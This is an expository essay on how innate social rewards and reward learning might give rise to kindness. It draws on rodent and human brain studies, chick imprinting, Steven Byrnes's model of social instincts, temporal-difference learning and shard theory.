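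How mice treat dead mice could help decide between these explanations, but the results conflict. Sun, Zhang and colleagues found that mice also tended dead mice for a time, which fits Arakawa's account, since the dead mice lay on their backs too. Cao and colleagues saw mice pull the tongues of living mice but not dead ones. If their dead mice lay in the same position as the anaesthetised ones, posture alone can't explain why the two were treated differently.

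The circuits behind the behaviour are better understood than its purpose. In *A neural basis for prosocial behavior toward unresponsive individuals*, Sun, Wu and Hong found that the medial amygdala, which handles social signals, detects a companion's unresponsive state and drives the grooming. Cao and colleagues increased or reduced the tongue-pulling by altering a pathway from the thalamus to the nucleus accumbens, which is involved in motivation. These pathways could trigger the behaviour without making it rewarding. A useful test would be whether a mouse learns to open a door to reach an unconscious companion, and keeps opening it only if its efforts wake the companion.

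Experiments on other kinds of distress come closer to this. Kitano, Yamagishi and colleagues (2022), in *Helping behavior in prairie voles*, put one vole in water and let another open a door to a dry area. The helpers opened the door faster over successive sessions, but not when the other vole was dry. Something about relieving the soaked vole or gaining its company must have strengthened the door-opening. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*, report that mice under matching stress groom cagemates in pain and lick their injuries. The researchers traced this to a pathway from the amygdala to the midbrain's reward system, which makes the mice repeat the care.

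Apparent helping can also have a non-social explanation. Mice will gnaw through a paper lid to free a cagemate from a tube, but *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice is Mediated by Their Interest* attributes this to interest in the tube. Testing mice with an empty tube is therefore as important as testing them with a trapped cagemate.

### Brain scans of people who give

Human evidence about the reward of helping comes largely from brain scans of adults. *The warm glow of kindness is real* (Ford, 2018) describes an analysis by Jo Cutler and Daniel Campbell-Meiklejohn at the University of Sussex of 36 studies, in which 1,150 people made generous decisions in a scanner. Some studies involved what the researchers called strategic giving, where the recipient could return the favour, and others involved what they called altruistic giving, where the giver had nothing to gain.

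Reward areas were active during both altruistic and strategic giving, but more active during strategic giving. Part of the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, was more active during altruistic giving. Brain activity therefore differs somewhat between the two kinds of giving, and reward areas can be active without a hidden hope of return.

None of this shows that the reward is innate. Money also activates reward areas, even though people have to learn to value it. Adults who are scanned have had decades of thanks and praise for sharing. Their pleasure in giving could come from imagined approval or from sympathy, both of which Byrnes thinks rest on innate rewards, or from the habit of thinking of themselves as generous.

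The activity doesn't even establish that giving is rewarding, because the same areas respond to other things, such as surprise. Russell Poldrack warned in 2006 against working backward from an active area to a mental state. Suppose the chance that giving is rewarding starts at 50 per cent, and that reward areas become active in 80 per cent of rewarding tasks and 40 per cent of other tasks. These figures are invented, but with them, activity raises the chance only to

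(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.67

Even if giving is rewarding, the reward may not be why people give. Someone who wants a hungry man to eat will be pleased when he does, and her pleasure may appear on a brain scan. But she is pleased because she wanted him to eat, and she might have given him the food even if she had expected to feel nothing. To find out whether the reward causes the giving, researchers would have to reduce the reward and see whether people gave less. The pleasure could also make her more likely to give next time, which a single scan would not show.

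The table compares the candidates.

| Candidate | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle touch | Rat pups learn to approach an odour that came with stroking; blocking noradrenaline prevents this | Shocks can have the same effect on very young pups; no comparable circuit experiment in humans |
| Company after isolation | Switching hypothalamic neurons on or off changes how much contact mice seek | The mice were adults with a lifetime of company |
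| Faces | Newborns follow face-like patterns within minutes of birth | The preference may be for top-heavy patterns, and attention is not reward |
| Smiles | Three-month-olds make more sounds when adults respond with smiles, noises and touch | Smiles had already come with food and comfort |
| Care of young | Destroying galanin neurons impairs care in mice; mother rats press a bar for pups | No single experiment shows that the inherited circuit rewards care in inexperienced animals |
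| Relief of another's distress | Some rats avoid a lever that shocks a neighbour; voles learn to free a soaked companion | Prior experience of pain seems to matter, and the helper may want only its own relief or company |
| Giving to others | Reward areas are active when adults give with nothing to gain | Adults have had years of praise for giving, and the activity may not cause it |

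## How can innate rewards reach learned concepts?

Most candidates for innate social rewards begin with something the senses detect directly, such as a stroke on the skin or a cry. But suppose the girl is staying with her grandmother when her mother phones to tell her that her brother has broken his arm. The girl hears only a few words in a calm voice, but she is upset. If an inherited circuit contributes to her reaction, it must respond to what she believes about her brother. Her concepts of him and of broken arms are learned, and they probably involve different neurons in every child's brain. The grounding problem is the question of how inherited circuits can respond to such concepts.

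### Why genes cannot look up a concept

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that inherited circuits cannot directly locate most learned concepts. He compared the genome to an engineer who wants an AI to care about trees. Before training, the engineer cannot write a program that finds the AI's concept of a tree, because nobody knows which parts of the network will hold it or in what form. A similar limit applies to genes, because they set up the reward circuits before the child has learned anything.

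Turner inferred that genes cannot specify a dedicated circuit that is active when someone is thinking about death, their family, cheating on a partner or another person's status, and inactive otherwise. Genes do influence every concept indirectly, much as an engineer influences a trained network by choosing the training method and the data. But making those choices does not let the engineer detect when the network is representing a tree.

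Unlike learned concepts, the nerve cells that carry signals out of the eye are in much the same place in everyone, so genes can connect them to a circuit that responds to cute faces and triggers reward. Turner's argument is therefore compatible with an inherited response to seeing a baby. It is harder to explain how genes could make adoptive parents worry about the baby while they are at work.

Turner thought that at least one of three conclusions must be true:

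- The genome has overcome the problem, and AI engineers can overcome it too.
- The genome has overcome it in a way that engineers cannot copy.
- The genome cannot directly reach the great majority of interesting thoughts and concepts.

He favoured the third conclusion. On this view, people come to care about their families through simpler inherited parts, such as sensory rewards and learning rules, combined with experience. It allows exceptions, however, and even one could matter a great deal. If another person's pain were the only concept genes could reach, that would already be a large part of an explanation of kindness.

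### Could a concept end up in a predictable place?

Perhaps genes can specify a circuit that connects to a learned concept without any search for that concept. If every child learns to see edges, then shapes, then people, the concept of a person might always form in about the same position relative to the visual areas, and the circuit could connect to that position.

Turner answered with the case of people born blind. In their brains, the areas that usually handle vision take on different work, so he expected their concept of a person to form somewhere quite different. A circuit wired to the usual position would miss that concept, and people born blind would lack any concern for others that depended on the circuit. But they do not seem to be less caring than other people.

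His assumption about where the concept forms is open to doubt. In 2009 Marina Bedny, Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Rebecca Saxe scanned adults who had been blind from birth while they listened to stories about what people believed. Much the same brain areas were active as in sighted adults, so at least some thinking about other people happens in predictable regions.

A brain region is still far too coarse to identify a particular thought. Steven Byrnes points out in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) that hearing that one acquaintance finds you cute can feel very different from hearing the same about another, although the brain builds both thoughts from the same kinds of information. A circuit that detected only which region was active could not distinguish "my brother is hurt" from "my brother is at school".

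### Picking out a concept by examples

A commenter on Turner's argument thought that genes might not need to specify where the brain stores a learned concept. If genes somehow stored a few pictures of trees, the brain could learn about the world and then look for the neuron that responded most strongly to all of them. Trees were only an illustration, but the commenter thought something similar could work for death, which follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves a person unable to affect anything.

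A rough calculation suggests that a few examples could narrow the search a great deal. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons. If each unrelated neuron had a 1 in 20 chance of responding to any one example, independently of the others, the number expected to respond to all of eight examples would be

16 × 10⁹ × 0.05⁸ ≈ 0.6

Real neurons match concepts less neatly. A neuron that responded to anything tall and green could pass a test for trees, so the examples would have to vary enough to exclude it. It is harder to explain how genes could store the examples and what in the brain would run the search at the right time.

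Turner replied that illness and powerlessness are also learned concepts, so they would be as hard for genes to reach as the concept of death. Another critic of the idea noted that adults often have to tell children that death is not a long sleep. People might also come to fear death simply because they would lose everything else they value.

A third reader suggested a simpler mechanism: an inherited face detector could store the face a baby sees most often and link it to reward. Turner agreed that genes could produce such a mechanism, but doubted that this would amount to finding the learned concept of family.

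He attached a probability to the idea that genes reach such concepts, and revised it three times.

| Date | Probability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Original argument, 2022 | Under 4% | A suitable circuit would need an elaborate workaround |
| Later in 2022 | About 8% | A conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo |
| 29 August 2022 | 3% | Criticism from the 1950s of claims that behaviour is innate, among other reasons |
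| 21 October 2024 | 30% | The discovery of gradient routing |

The first figure was for a circuit that detects thoughts about other people, and the second was for access to several interesting kinds of thought.

In the 1950s, the psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected that calling a behaviour innate does nothing to explain how it develops. Konrad Lorenz had treated a chick's pecking as innate, but Zing-Yang Kuo had traced it to movements that develop inside the egg. Lehrman's objection is a good reason to keep investigating, but it is weak evidence about which concepts genes can reach.

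Gradient routing, a method Turner helped develop for training artificial neural networks, controls which parts of a network learn from which data. Engineers can use it to choose in advance which part will hold what the network learns about a topic. If brains did something similar, genes could connect a circuit to that part. Turner said it was unclear whether they do. Going from 3 to 30 per cent multiplies the odds by about 14, which is a large change to base on evidence that a method works in artificial networks. An animal that links an inherited preference to something it has learned would be better evidence.

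### How a chick learns which hen to follow

Newly hatched chicks must stay close to their mother, but genes cannot specify what one particular hen looks like. In the 1980s Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and colleagues at Cambridge found that two separate processes solve this problem.

The first is a crude inherited preference. Chicks raised in the dark came to prefer a stuffed jungle fowl to a red box, although they had never seen either. They needed little more than the features of a head and neck in the right arrangement, and a stuffed polecat attracted them about as much as a fowl. Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues reported in 2005 that inexperienced chicks also preferred to approach dots that moved like a walking animal rather than dots that moved at random, but showed no preference between a hen's movement and a cat's.

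The second process is learning to recognise an individual. In 1984 Horn and Brian McCabe damaged a small area of the forebrain in some chicks. The damage greatly weakened a preference for a red box the chicks had learned to follow, but had much less effect on a preference for a stuffed fowl. Johnson and Horn later found that chicks with this damage could not tell a familiar fowl from an unfamiliar one. Normally the crude preference keeps a chick near its mother and looking at her, so the chick learns to recognise the right hen.

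Such objects can also act as rewards. In the late 1960s Patrick Bateson and Ellen Reese showed that day-old chicks and ducklings would learn to step on a pedal that switched on a flashing light.

Byrnes has sketched how this could work in goslings, though he calls the sketch casual speculation. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a simple detector in the midbrain responds to anything that roughly resembles a mother. It sends a teaching signal to a group of learning cells that receive detailed visual information, and the cells adjust until they respond strongly to whatever the gosling is looking at. When the period ends, the teaching signal stops and the cells keep their learned response. Because genes determine where the cells' output goes, they can connect it to reward without specifying what the mother looks like.

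Imprinting solves a version of the grounding problem, but it has limitations. A gosling can imprint on a boot or a box. A reader also pointed out that if the cells stop learning so early, they may recognise the mother less well as she changes, or as the gosling's representation of her changes. Byrnes replied that another mechanism might take over by then. Imprinting attaches a bird to an individual it can see, so it doesn't by itself explain how the girl responds to a sentence about someone she can't see.

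### From seeing a person to thinking of one

Byrnes's proposal for humans also uses a crude detector to teach a learning system, but the teaching continues throughout life.

The detectors are in the brainstem. One might respond to a small dark shape that moves like a spider, so it would also respond to some centipedes and miss a spider that kept still. Others would respond to faces, voices or the way people walk. Byrnes thinks the detectors for people all switch on a single signal, which he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of one's own species). He is confident that such detectors exist because nearly all animals treat their own species differently from everything else. He doesn't know where the flag is, but his best guess is the part of the hypothalamus that affects how mice treat pups.

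Next come the predictors, small groups of neurons mostly in the amygdala and nearby areas. Each learns to anticipate one inherited signal from whatever the cortex is representing at the time. In the simplest version, every active concept adds its weight to the prediction, and each weight then changes by

learning rate × (actual signal − predicted signal)

Suppose the concept "spider" starts with a weight of 0, an actual spider produces an alarm signal of 1, and the learning rate is 0.2. After one encounter the weight is 0.2, after two it is 0.36, and after five it is about 0.67. If someone then tells you there is a spider behind you, the concept becomes active and the predictor produces an alarm of about 0.67, even though you have not seen one. The inherited circuits can treat that prediction as if the detector had responded.

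Each time the detector responds, whatever the cortex is representing at that moment becomes a labeled example, so genes don't need to store any examples.

Byrnes explains in *Social drives 1* (2025) why the prediction must feed into the reward signal itself. If the signal depended only on what a person could see, shutting their eyes would make the spider's presence feel fine, and they would learn to do that. Because the prediction also affects the signal, believing that the spider is still there remains unpleasant even with their eyes shut. In the same way, the girl's belief that her brother is hurt can be unpleasant even when he is miles away.

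### What was she thinking about when it happened?

A predictor can easily learn the wrong thing. If the girl is daydreaming about the beach when a spider appears, the predictor might link the alarm to beaches. Byrnes suggests the brainstem prevents this by controlling attention. When the detector responds, it turns her eyes toward the spider and forces the cortex to represent what she is seeing. The learning rate rises while she attends to the sight and falls almost to zero when she remembers or imagines.

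In the comments under *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a critic said this control was not selective enough. If a spider lands on an exercise bike in a dark basement, the person must be paying attention to the bike too, yet nobody becomes afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes thinks the predictor does learn to treat bikes, along with that basement and its lighting, as slight evidence of danger, and that later encounters with harmless bikes remove the effect. The fear would be noticeable if the person found spiders on five different bikes.

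Byrnes's answer fits findings on fear in rats. A rat that receives shocks after a tone in one cage later freezes in that cage even without the tone. So learning spreads to the surroundings, although this does not show that the brainstem limits the spread as he proposes.

### Reading another person's feelings

So far the predictors can signal to the inherited circuits that the girl is thinking about a person, but they also need to signal how that person feels.

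Her concept of pain develops largely from her own body's signals. While she attends to her body, the concept is active when she hurts and inactive when she doesn't. Byrnes proposes that when the flag comes on, it withdraws her attention from those signals for a fraction of a second. Other things can then activate the concept, such as her brother's face or the news about his arm. A predictor that learned from her own pain responds as usual. Because the flag is on at that moment, the inherited circuits can treat the response as information about someone else, without having to identify which neurons represent her brother.

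For this to work, the predictor must stop learning when a child sees someone else in pain. Suppose it doesn't, and let *w*₁ be the weight for "pain" and *w*₂ the weight for "someone else". Her own injuries have set *w*₁ to 1, and *w*₂ is still 0. When her brother falls over, both concepts are active and the predictor predicts pain of 1, but the pain signal from her own body is 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, each weight drops by 0.1, so the response to his next fall is only 0.8. After many injuries to both children, the weights settle at *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = −1. The predictor then predicts her own pain correctly and no longer responds to his.

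Ordinary learning would therefore remove the girl's sympathy. But if the learning rate is zero whenever she isn't paying attention to her own body, *w*₂ stays at 0 and his pain keeps producing the full signal.

Byrnes does not think this brief readout is empathy in the usual sense, since it requires only that the girl has learned to associate her brother's face with a feeling. It also works only for feelings, because her inherited circuits have signals for pain, pleasure and fear but nothing that corresponds to saxophones. If she imagines her brother looking at a saxophone, those circuits cannot use that information.

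One reader doubted that the thought "she's happy" overlaps enough with "I'm happy" for this to work, and suggested that people inherit direct responses to facial expressions. Byrnes compared the two thoughts to "I am juggling" and "you are juggling", which differ but share the concept of juggling. He also argued that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions without seeing facial expressions.

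Brain scans give him partial support. In 2004 Tania Singer and colleagues scanned 16 women while either they or their partners received painful shocks, and found that parts of the insula and the anterior cingulate were active in both cases. But in 2016 Anjali Krishnan and colleagues reported that the detailed activity pattern that predicted people's own pain did not predict their reactions to pictures of other people's injuries. A 2015 experiment by Markus Rütgen and colleagues is more informative because it manipulated pain. They reported that a placebo painkiller reduced both people's own pain and their empathy for someone else's, and that a drug that blocks the body's opioids counteracted the effect. Feeling pain and responding to another's pain therefore seem to share some mechanisms, but none of these studies tested for a brief switch of attention.

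### Sympathy and spite

The readout needs a further circuit to make the other person's feelings matter. Byrnes proposes one that takes account of two other things: whether the other person counts as a friend or an enemy, and how important the encounter feels. A simplified formula for it would be

reward = *p* × *f* × *a*

Here *p* is how pleased the other person seems, with negative numbers for displeasure. *f* is positive for friends and negative for enemies. *a* is the momentary rise in arousal on noticing the person, which Byrnes treats as a measure of how high the stakes feel. The numbers below are invented.

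| Who is hurt | *p* | *f* | *a* | Reward to the girl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her brother | −1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.72 |
| A classmate she hardly knows | −1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.06 |
| A boy who bullies her | −1 | −0.5 | 0.6 | +0.30 |

The same circuit produces compassion or spite, depending on the sign of *f*. Byrnes expects several other inherited circuits to set *f*, partly according to whether good things happen around the person. He suspects that "friend" and "enemy" are two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, as the neurons for hunger and fullness do in the hypothalamus.

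Experience affects whom rats will help. In 2014 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found that rats released trapped strangers of their own strain, but released strangers of another strain only if they had lived with a rat of that strain. Byrnes cites this work but says the behavior does not require his circuit, since rats might simply find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding. He had found no evidence on whether rats go out of their way to hurt rats they dislike.

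Byrnes calls the reward that comes from a friend's feelings "sympathy reward." It gives the girl a reason to help her brother, but also a reason to avoid noticing that he needs help. She can reduce her discomfort by looking away, deciding that he is exaggerating, thinking of him as an enemy or as unimportant, or no longer seeing him as a person with feelings. Byrnes thinks the real puzzle is why people ever pay attention to a suffering friend. Part of his answer is that anxiety keeps pulling attention back and that people like to think of themselves as compassionate.

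People who feel sympathy can also misjudge what the other person wants. Byrnes suggests that the brain by default attributes to others the feelings it would have in their place, which may be why 14-month-olds offered an adult the crackers that they liked themselves. He first attributed such mistakes to a false belief that other people share one's tastes. By 2026 he leaned toward the view that thoughts about oneself and thoughts about others interfere with one another, even when the person knows that tastes differ. If so, learning what other people like would not entirely prevent these mistakes.

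### Why the same circuit would make people want approval

Byrnes once thought that the desire for approval needed a separate circuit, but he now thinks the circuit for compassion also produces it. When someone makes eye contact with the girl, turns to face her or calls her name, this strongly activates her detectors for people, and that person is usually thinking about her. She is therefore most sensitive to another person's pleasure at moments when that pleasure is often about her. Reward then strengthens whatever made people pleased with her, and she comes to want their approval.

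He divides the circuit's effects into four kinds of reward.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: I want them to be happy | Approval reward: I want them to think well of me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: I want them to suffer | Provocation reward: I want to pick a fight with them |

In the story of the hug, her brother's relief would bring sympathy reward, and her mother's smile would bring approval reward. Only the sympathy reward directly favours his welfare. Under Byrnes's theory, one circuit can therefore produce both kindness and the wish to look kind, and the two will often occur together.

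An account of value formation also has to explain why compassion and the desire for approval can differ in strength within one person. Byrnes suggests that some people react weakly to a voice across the room but strongly to eye contact, so they mostly learn from the circuit to seek approval. Others react strongly to people who are not thinking about them and avoid eye contact because it is overwhelming, so they mostly learn compassion. He thinks this may explain why many autistic people care less about approval than about others' feelings. He also expects that people who are hard to arouse, such as thrill-seekers, will tend to care more about status than compassion, but says he has not checked.

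Imagined approval can be rewarding too, because the predictors respond to thoughts. Byrnes thinks this explains why people follow norms when nobody is watching, and feel proud when they do. One reader accepted this but doubted that approval could explain why people began to punish others for breaking norms. The reader argued that before anyone did this, punishing a liar would not have shown onlookers that the punisher valued honesty. Byrnes replied that people would first have become angry for other reasons, such as missing out on pizza because a sister wanted sushi. Once everyone had learned that anger signals disapproval, people could show anger to win the approval of others who shared their norms.

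### What is established, and what would test the rest

Byrnes is most confident about the sensory detectors and the predictors. He also feels "pretty good" about the control of attention and the readout of feelings, but considers the circuits for sympathy, spite and approval much more speculative and, at best, oversimplified. In the third version of his preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (May 2026), he still calls the proposal a sketch.

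The experimental evidence supports a similar ranking. Researchers have repeatedly shown that the amygdala is involved in learning which sights and sounds predict pain, and that animals inherit responses to simple sensory cues. It is less certain whether human newborns have a specific detector for faces. Nobody has found the flag, the brief loss of attention to the body, or the neurons for "friend" and "enemy".

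Byrnes suggests looking for the flag by finding neurons in the brainstem that detect members of the same species, tracing their outputs and studying each destination. A complete map of the connections in a mouse's brain would make this much easier. The right neurons should be active when a mouse meets a companion, and also when something merely reminds it of one. Silencing them should weaken the mouse's reaction to a companion's pain but not to its own.

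The loss of attention might be measurable in people. Electrodes on the scalp can record the brain's response to each heartbeat, and if Byrnes is right, that response should weaken for a fraction of a second after someone makes eye contact. If it stayed the same or grew stronger, that would be evidence against the proposed readout of feelings.

People born unable to feel pain provide another test, because their own injuries could never have trained a predictor for pain. In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues compared 12 such people with others who feel pain normally. The 12 rated pain lower when they read about injuries or watched videos of people in pain who showed no reaction. But they judged pain from facial expressions about as well as the others did. Byrnes's proposal predicts the lower ratings. It is also compatible with the facial-expression result, since these people had felt other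 kinds of displeasure and had seen many faces in pain. That result does show, though, that people can learn to recognise a feeling they have never had.

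## How does reward become a value?

A value can last for decades, but a reward, such as the pleasure the girl feels when her brother calms down, lasts a few seconds. To contribute to kindness, that pleasure has to change her brain so that she acts differently the next time he cries and eventually cares how he feels even when she has nothing to gain. Researchers know a good deal about how reward changes behaviour, but much less about how it could produce caring.

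### Learning from surprise

In most models of reward learning, the brain learns from the difference between the reward it expected and the reward it received. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed the standard version in the 1980s. It uses a quantity called the temporal-difference error:

δ = *r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

*V*(*s*) is the future reward the child's brain expects in her present situation, *s*. She acts, receives a reward *r* (which may be zero) and enters a new situation, *s*′. The factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If δ is positive, things have gone better than expected, so the brain raises *V*(*s*) by a fraction of δ, set by the learning rate, and strengthens the action she took.

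Suppose the girl's brother is crying. She hugs him, he calms down, and then he smiles, which gives her a reward of 1 and ends the episode. All values start at 0, *γ* is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.5.

| Trial | Error as he calms down | New value of "he is crying" | Error as he smiles | New value of "he is calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | 0.225 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.75 |
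| 3 | 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.225 = 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 0.875 |

On the first trial only the smile surprises her, and the hug gets no credit. By the second trial she has begun to expect a smile once he is calm, so an error occurs earlier, when he calms down, and strengthens the hug. After many trials the two values settle at 0.9 and 1, and nothing surprises her any more. If he failed to smile on the fourth trial, the error would be −0.875.

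In this example, she could also learn to make him cry. Once "he is crying" has a value of 0.9, she can reach a higher-valued situation by pinching him while he is playing quietly, which has a value of 0. The error is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the rule strengthens pinching. This doesn't happen if his crying is unpleasant enough for her. With a reward of −2 when he starts to cry, the error after a pinch is −1.19, so the rule weakens pinching. An account of kindness therefore needs to include both smiles and something that makes another person's distress unpleasant, as Byrnes's sympathy reward does.

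### Does dopamine carry the error?

In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that received drops of juice. An unexpected drop set off a burst of activity. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal came before the juice, the burst came at the signal, and the juice had little effect. If the juice didn't arrive, the neurons briefly went quiet at the moment the monkeys expected it. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out in 1997 that δ behaves the same way.

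Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues showed in 2013 that the activity of dopamine neurons can cause learning. If a rat already knows that one cue means sugar, it learns little about a second cue that appears alongside the first, because it expects the sugar. When the researchers activated the rats' dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived, the rats did learn about the second cue.

Some neuroscientists now doubt that dopamine carries this error. Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues argued in 2022 that animals learn backward, by working out which events tend to come before a reward. They gave mice sugar at random times and found that the dopamine response to the sugar grew with experience, which the usual temporal-difference models do not predict. Samuel Gershman and colleagues replied in 2024 that prediction-error models can explain many such results if they describe the animal's knowledge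 of its situation more accurately. In 2025 Lechen Qian, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues reported dopamine signals that a model of this kind explained better than Jeong and Namboodiri's theory.

Dopamine also seems to do more than attach value to things. Melissa Sharpe and colleagues reported in 2017 that it helps rats learn that one neutral event leads to another.

Researchers agree that dopamine helps animals learn from reward, but they disagree about what animals credit for a reward and how fast they do so. In a 2023 preprint, Dennis Burke, Namboodiri and colleagues reported that mice needed only about a tenth as many rewards to learn when the rewards came ten times further apart. If children learn in the same way, comforting someone on a few memorable, widely spaced occasions could matter as much as doing so dozens of times in quick succession.

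### Habits, plans and learned reinforcers

Reward can have different effects on the brain, and several of them could produce the same behavior, such as a hug. A habit is a tendency to do something in a certain situation, regardless of how much the person now values the result. A plan depends on expecting a result and wanting it. A learned reinforcer, such as a smile, is something the person has come to value for itself.

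To tell whether an action is a habit or a plan, psychologists make its reward worthless and see whether the action continues. In the early 1980s Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food, then paired the food with illness. Rats that had been trained only a little pressed less, so they had been pressing to get the food. Adams found that rats with much more training kept pressing, as if from habit. This effect of long training has been hard to reproduce in people, and Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts in 2018.

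A learned reinforcer can also survive this test, so telling it from a habit takes a further step. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes how John Parkinson and colleagues did this in 2005. Rats first learned that a cue came before sugar water. The researchers then paired the sugar water with a chemical that made the rats ill. When the rats were later given a lever that produced only the cue, they pressed it. The lever was new to them, so pressing it could not have been an old habit. They also had no reason to want the sugar water, so they had come to value the cue for itself.

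Rigoli also discusses a 1980 experiment by Robert Rescorla in which rats were exposed to a cue followed by food, and later to a tone followed by the cue. When the food lost its value, the rats stopped reacting to the cue but still reacted to the tone. Something several steps away from the original reward may therefore depend on it less. If smiles become rewarding to a child because they accompany food and cuddles, and a friend's good mood becomes rewarding because it accompanies smiles, the child may go on wanting her friend to be happy whether or not she is hungry. But nobody has tested whether rats would work to hear such a tone after the food has lost its value.

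Similar tests could show what the girl has learned from comforting her brother.

| What past reward has left behind | Hugging hurts his broken arm | She can leave him a present but will never see him open it |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of hugging | She hugs him anyway | She does nothing |
| A plan to win her mother's praise | She does whatever her mother will praise | She leaves it if her mother will find out |
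| His smile as a learned reinforcer | She tries to make him laugh | She has little reason to leave it |
| Wanting him to feel better | She fetches help | She leaves it |

These rows simplify what happens in a real child. The gift is the hardest case to explain, because his pleasure is a learned reinforcer that she never experiences, so it cannot reward her directly. Either her brain has to treat the thought of his pleasure as rewarding, or she needs another reason to leave the gift.

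Learned reinforcers also tend to fade. Rigoli notes that animals gradually stop working for one if it keeps appearing without the original reward. He contrasts this with evidence that people acquire most of their ethical values before adulthood and largely keep them. The original rewards may never fully stop, since friends continue to smile. Alternatively, the learning may persist without showing in behavior. After a conditioned response has faded in one place, it can return when the animal meets the signal somewhere else, though researchers have not established whether learned reinforcers recover this way.

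Something like a habit may contribute to people's reluctance to hurt others. In 2012, Fiery Cushman and colleagues asked people to perform pretend violence, such as firing a fake gun into the experimenter's face. Participants knew that nobody would be hurt, but their blood vessels narrowed, a sign of stress. They narrowed more than when participants watched someone else do the same things or performed equally strenuous harmless actions. People therefore seem to react partly to the act itself and not only to the victim's suffering.

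Cushman has since suggested that the brain stores a negative value for such acts, learned from their usual results. But hardly anyone has shot someone in the face, so the value would have to spread from more common acts such as hitting. Pulling the trigger might also make people imagine a real shooting more vividly than watching does. Under either explanation, people could be averse to the act without being concerned for the victim. For example, someone might be unable to fire the gun but willing to order another person to do it.

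### How a baby comes to want juice

Shard theory tries to explain how reward produces something that works more like a want than a habit. In Pope and Turner's example of a baby and juice, reward at first strengthens little more than a reflex to reach out when a juice pouch is in view. On other occasions it strengthens different movements that led to juice, such as turning around to look for the pouch. Once the baby has a concept of juice and can foresee some results of its actions, reward can strengthen the choice of plans that lead to juice, including plans the baby has never tried.

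By the end, the baby has a "juice shard", a set of influences that become active in situations like those where it used to get juice. Pope and Turner describe shards as bidding for plans. Suppose the juice shard adds 5 to the appeal of any plan that leads to juice when a pouch is in view, and 1 when it isn't, while another shard always adds 3 to plans that keep the baby near its mother. The baby will leave its mother for a pouch it can see but won't go looking for one in another room, even though its values are the same in both cases. These numbers are invented, and the theory includes no way to measure the real ones.

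Pope and Turner argue that the baby ends up wanting juice rather than the reward signal because reward strengthens the thoughts that were active when it arrived, and those thoughts were about juice. The baby has no concept of its own reward circuits. By the time it is old enough to learn about them, it already has shards concerned with juice, toys and people, and it judges new plans by those. A plan to stimulate the reward circuit with an electrode involves none of these things, so the child has no shard that favours it.

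In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to stimulate parts of their own brains. This fits shard theory well enough, though it might look like evidence that animals want reward itself. Each press led straight to reward, so the rats acquired a strong tendency to press. The theory implies that a rat that had only watched another rat press the lever would not have this tendency.

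One critic of the theory, who had studied reward systems for more than 20 years, thought that humans are different because they can reflect on what makes them feel good and then aim at it. Some people do take drugs for the feeling. But addiction also gives the theory some support, because learning can fix on the drug rather than the pleasure. According to Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, people in the late stages of addiction may want a drug intensely while hardly enjoying it.

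The same reasoning could explain how the girl comes to want her brother to feel better, not just to see him smile. But several thoughts were active when she was rewarded, including "hug him" and "Mum is watching". Which thought the reward strengthens most depends on how her experiences vary. If he sometimes smiles when their mother is out, and sometimes after a joke instead of a hug, "he feels better" predicts the reward more reliably than the other thoughts do. If she only comforted him in front of their mother, she would have much less chance to learn whether the reward depended on his feeling better or on their mother watching.

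### Near and distant children

In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer asked readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Almost everyone thinks they should wade in even if it ruins their clothes, yet few people give what those clothes cost to save a child in another country. Pope and Turner explain the difference by people's history of reward. People have mostly helped children face to face and seen them cheer up, so the shard that favours helping is strongest when a child is in view. Merely knowing that a child somewhere is in danger resembles those occasions much less.

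Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s show how strong the effect of nearness can be. An experimenter told people to give someone increasingly severe electric shocks, which were fake. About 65 per cent went to the highest level when the victim was in another room, compared with 40 per cent when he was in the same room and 30 per cent when they had to hold his hand on the shock plate.

One weakness of this explanation is that it came after the facts. Someone who thinks selection favoured care for neighbours would expect the same results, because our ancestors could not help anyone far away. The two explanations make different predictions about people with unusual histories. Shard theory predicts that children who grew up comforting a grandparent mainly by telephone would later respond more strongly than other adults to people they can only hear. Nobody seems to have tested this.

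Pope and Turner do say that the theory rules some things out. Their example is the made-up claim that people become timid near tall sunflowers, which the theory implies is false because no ordinary history of reward would produce that timidity. The example is fair but easy. For most real behaviour, someone who already knows the result can think of a plausible history that leads to it.

Patience is a better test. Many people would take 500 dollars today over 505 dollars tomorrow, but would wait 366 days for 505 dollars rather than 365 days for 500. Pope and Turner suggest that immediate and distant opportunities activate different shards, but concede that they can't satisfactorily explain why. Pigeons show a similar reversal. In 1972 Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green found that pigeons preferred two seconds of food at once to four seconds of food after a short wait. When the pigeons could choose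 well in advance, most pecked a key that left only the larger reward available. Since pigeons have no experience of managing money and haven't been taught to value patience, a general feature of how brains weigh delays may explain both cases better than separate shards do.

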